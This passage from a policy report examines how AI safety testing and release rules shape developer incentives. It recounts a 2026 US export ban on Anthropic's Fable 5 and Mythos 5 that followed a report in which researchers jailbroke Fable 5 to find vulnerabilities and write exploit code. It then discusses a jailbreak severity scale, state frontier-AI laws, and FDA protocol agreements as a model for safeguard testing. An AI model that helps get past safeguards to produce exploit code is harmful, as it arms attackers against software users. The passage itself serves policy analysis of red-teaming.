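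Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The Commerce Department then barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

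The dates below come from the order and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the export restriction at 5:21 pm and suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
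| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Anthropic says the government gave no details of the danger in its letter. The restriction followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic also says the government's testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

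Anthropic had already paid for a lot of evaluation. It reports that the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. It also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Anthropic was trying to prevent universal jailbreaks and said that narrower ones would probably be found. It did not know that it could lose the right to sell the model over a narrow one, and it argued that applying that standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Even early testing with the government had not protected the company. A developer in this position has less reason to pay for another thousand hours of testing, because it can pass every test it knows about and still be barred from releasing the model.

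But the restriction probably also led to more evaluation. On the day the government lifted it, Anthropic promised officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If companies and officials adopted such a scale, a developer would have a better idea of which findings might lead to a ban.

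Some of this cooperation predated the restriction, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in good relations with officials who could impose another one. It also put part of its effort into a problem it considered minor, training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. An unexplained penalty can evidently make a developer spend more, though partly on whatever the government happened to notice.

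### Why developers asked for published rules

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also wants the same rules for all frontier developers, so that cyber defenders and others can count on access to powerful models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped the August framework would have "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for releasing models safely and quickly. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports a request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which gave the company its own reason to want clarity.

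Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours a review of up to 30 days that is voluntary at first and might later become mandatory. Business Standard reports that his version would cover biological threats and agents' attempts to evade safeguards as well as cyber attacks. It would apply to open and closed models from any country, and reviewers would update the tests every quarter. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised interventions worse than anything his predecessor had proposed.

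These requests show that developers value predictability, but not that it would make them test more. Lehane and Anthropic justified it mainly as a way to get models to users. A company can want a clear standard because it would prepare for one, or because a clear standard is easier to meet at the lowest cost.

Secrecy can even raise spending. Suppose a developer must reach a required level of protection on a 100-point scale, and each point costs $2 million in safeguards and tests. If the level is publicly set at 60, the developer spends $120 million on any model worth more than that. Now suppose the level is secret and equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. For a model worth $500 million, each extra point in that range adds $12.5 million to the expected return, so the developer goes to 80 and spends $160 million. For a model worth $150 million, the developer spends nothing and drops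 the model, because reaching 80 would cost more than the model is worth and any lower level carries too high a risk of failure.

In this example, a secret standard makes a rich developer more careful and drives a smaller one out, which supports the complaint about who has seen the American framework. The example also assumes that developers know what the scale measures. But Anthropic made Fable 5's filters stricter than any earlier model's and was still unprepared for a kind of result it did not expect to matter.

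A review also needs staff. The government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The hypothetical $10 million test described earlier would use up the centre's entire annual budget.

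### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers write the standard they must meet. The main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets and tests for capability thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois' SB 315 adds audits.

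Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must define in advance their criteria for deciding whether a serious large-scale risk is acceptable, including levels of measurable capability. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable by those criteria. This requirement is closer to a fixed criterion than anything in SB 53. The developer still chooses the levels but has to justify them to a regulator.

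A law that makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The sample promise earlier in the report required a trial with at least 200 participants. If a company put that promise in its legal framework and the evaluator recruited 195, the company would be in violation. If its lawyers had written "an adequately sized trial" instead, it would comply with 195 and probably with 100. The company could still run the larger trial, but its safety team could no longer cite a required number when somebody wanted to cut the budget, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had fallen short.

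The fine is too small to add much to the incentive to test. In the earlier example of a $900 million model, a $1 million fine would add less than $1 million to the expected gain from testing. A lawsuit by the state would also bring publicity and legal costs, which may matter more to a company than the fine. Vague wording helps the company avoid the fine, the publicity and the legal costs.

Audits could make the problem better or worse. If auditors check only whether a company followed its framework, the company can pass most easily by keeping the framework vague. If they also judge whether the framework is adequate, the company has a reason to include details that will convince them.

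It is not clear that developers have begun to write less. In November, *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, listed the required level of detail among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. The law is meant to generate evidence about risks by trusting companies to design their own precautions and letting government verify their claims, and a vague framework gives government little to verify. Two contributors to the paper have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have an interest in how California decides.

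Only a few signs suggest that developers have written less. OpenAI's legal framework uses the loose wording "may take place" for risk assessment. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Karnofsky gave reasons other than the law for that change. A better test would count the numerical thresholds, deadlines and named tests in each company's documents before and after January 2026, and compare companies the law covers with those it doesn't. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It might also show that the law made some companies write a framework for the first time.

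Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain. They could also make precise promises less legally risky by excusing a company that narrowly misses a numerical commitment if it reports the shortfall promptly and corrects it.

### How a weak safety floor can backfire

A legal minimum can leave products less safe than no minimum at all. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a company called the generalist builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for customers. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist brings the finished product to β₁. In the simplest version of their model, safer products earn more, and the companies' profits are

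generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

In this model, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of adding safety. Because the cost depends on the square of the amount added, two companies that add one unit each spend less in total than one company that adds two.

Suppose that r is 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, so the product ends up at 2. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 1.8. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 however safe the product is when it receives it. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies but goes no further, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8 as a result of the law.

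| Legal minimum | Safety added by generalist | Safety of product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 for the specialist | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 2 for the generalist, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A stronger floor on the specialist raises safety, but the generalist captures all the profit. With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation, because each benefits from the other's spending and knows that the law requires it. These figures are based on a fixed revenue split, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split once they know the law.

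Laufer and colleagues show that weak floors backfire when they apply only to specialists, so their result is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. It does not predict the effects of SB 53, which regulates the companies that build general models. A developer might similarly cut its own testing if it expected the government to test its model anyway, but this extends the paper's argument. In the paper's model, both companies know exactly how safe the product is and have no reason to evaluate it.

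### Agreeing on a trial before paying for it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Since 1997, the law has let companies ask the agency to agree to the design of an important trial before it starts, through a procedure called special protocol assessment. The company submits a plan that gives details including the number of patients, the outcome it will measure and the method of analysis. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days.

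A written agreement binds the FDA. After the trial begins, the agency can change its requirements only if the company consents or if a senior reviewer identifies a substantial new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the drug still has to prove safe and effective.

An invented example shows why this can lead to more testing. A company is considering a $100 million trial of a drug that would be worth $200 million if approved. The drug has a 60 percent chance of doing well in the trial. Without an agreement, there is also a 25 percent chance that the FDA will reject the trial's design afterwards. The company can expect $90 million from approval, less than the trial costs, so it does not run the trial. An agreement removes the uncertainty about the design without making the standard less demanding. The company can then expect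 $120 million, so it runs the trial.

The FDA sometimes withdraws an agreement. Amarin, a drug company, tested its fish-oil medicine Vascepa in a trial called ANCHOR under a special protocol assessment. The trial met its goal of lowering patients' triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. But in October 2013 the FDA rescinded the agreement because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Amarin had to wait for the results of another trial, which directly counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events in more than 8,000 patients. That trial also succeeded, and the FDA approved wider use of Vascepa in December 2019.

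The agency's reversal delayed Amarin by about six years, the kind of setback a protocol agreement is supposed to prevent. The reversal also preserved the standard, because the larger trial measured what patients and doctors cared about. Amarin had good reason to finish that trial, since it could not market the drug for the wider use otherwise.

### Evidence from medical devices

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) uses FDA records to compare approval times for the first high-risk medical device of each new kind with those for later devices of the same kind. The first devices took 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

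Stern found that approval times were meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a kind of device. They had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the delay probably doesn't come from reviewers needing more time to understand new technology. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they find it harder to bear the extra delay.

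Stern's results support the claim that published criteria make approval faster and cheaper for companies. In the report's formula, that lowers D, the cost of delay, which makes a test more worthwhile. However, she measured approval times and market entry, not spending on trials. The FDA also doesn't choose at random which devices get guidelines. It may write them first for the devices its reviewers understand best, and those would probably have been approved faster anyway.

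### What carries over to AI

Special protocol assessment works because a company cannot sell a drug without approval, which puts r close to 1 in the formula. Without that legal bar, a government could still offer to approve test designs in advance, but a developer could ignore an answer it disliked. American developers can prepare for the voluntary review, which has no power to block a release. They cannot count on that review to protect them, because export controls can still end a release suddenly.

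The FDA's authority also begins before a drug is sold. A company must normally apply to the agency and wait 30 days before it first gives a new one to people, and the agency can stop the trial. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer's own staff use a new model, the stage at which several of the 2026 incidents occurred.

A drug doesn't change during a trial, but an AI developer may replace its model in that time, so an agreement covering one model would soon be useless. An agency could instead agree on a method, with fixed rules for choosing tasks, recruiting participants and scoring, and let the developer apply it to each new model. The FDA has done something similar for medical devices since the end of 2022. It can approve a plan for future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for changes the plan covers.

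The outcome that a trial measures is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI-assisted catastrophes the way cardiologists count heart attacks, so every AI safety test measures a substitute, such as whether novices can complete a harmless laboratory task. That substitute may turn out to be as misleading as triglycerides were for heart attacks. An agency would therefore need the same right to reopen an agreement when new evidence appears, and would probably use it more often than the FDA does. Each reopening would give developers slightly less reason to trust the next agreement.

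Safeguard tests may be the best place to start. An agency and a developer could agree in advance how many skilled attackers will try to defeat a filter, for how long, and which kinds of jailbreak count as a failure. The same procedure would work for the next model with few changes. With such a procedure, Anthropic would have known before 9 June whether a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon reported was enough to keep Fable 5 off the market.
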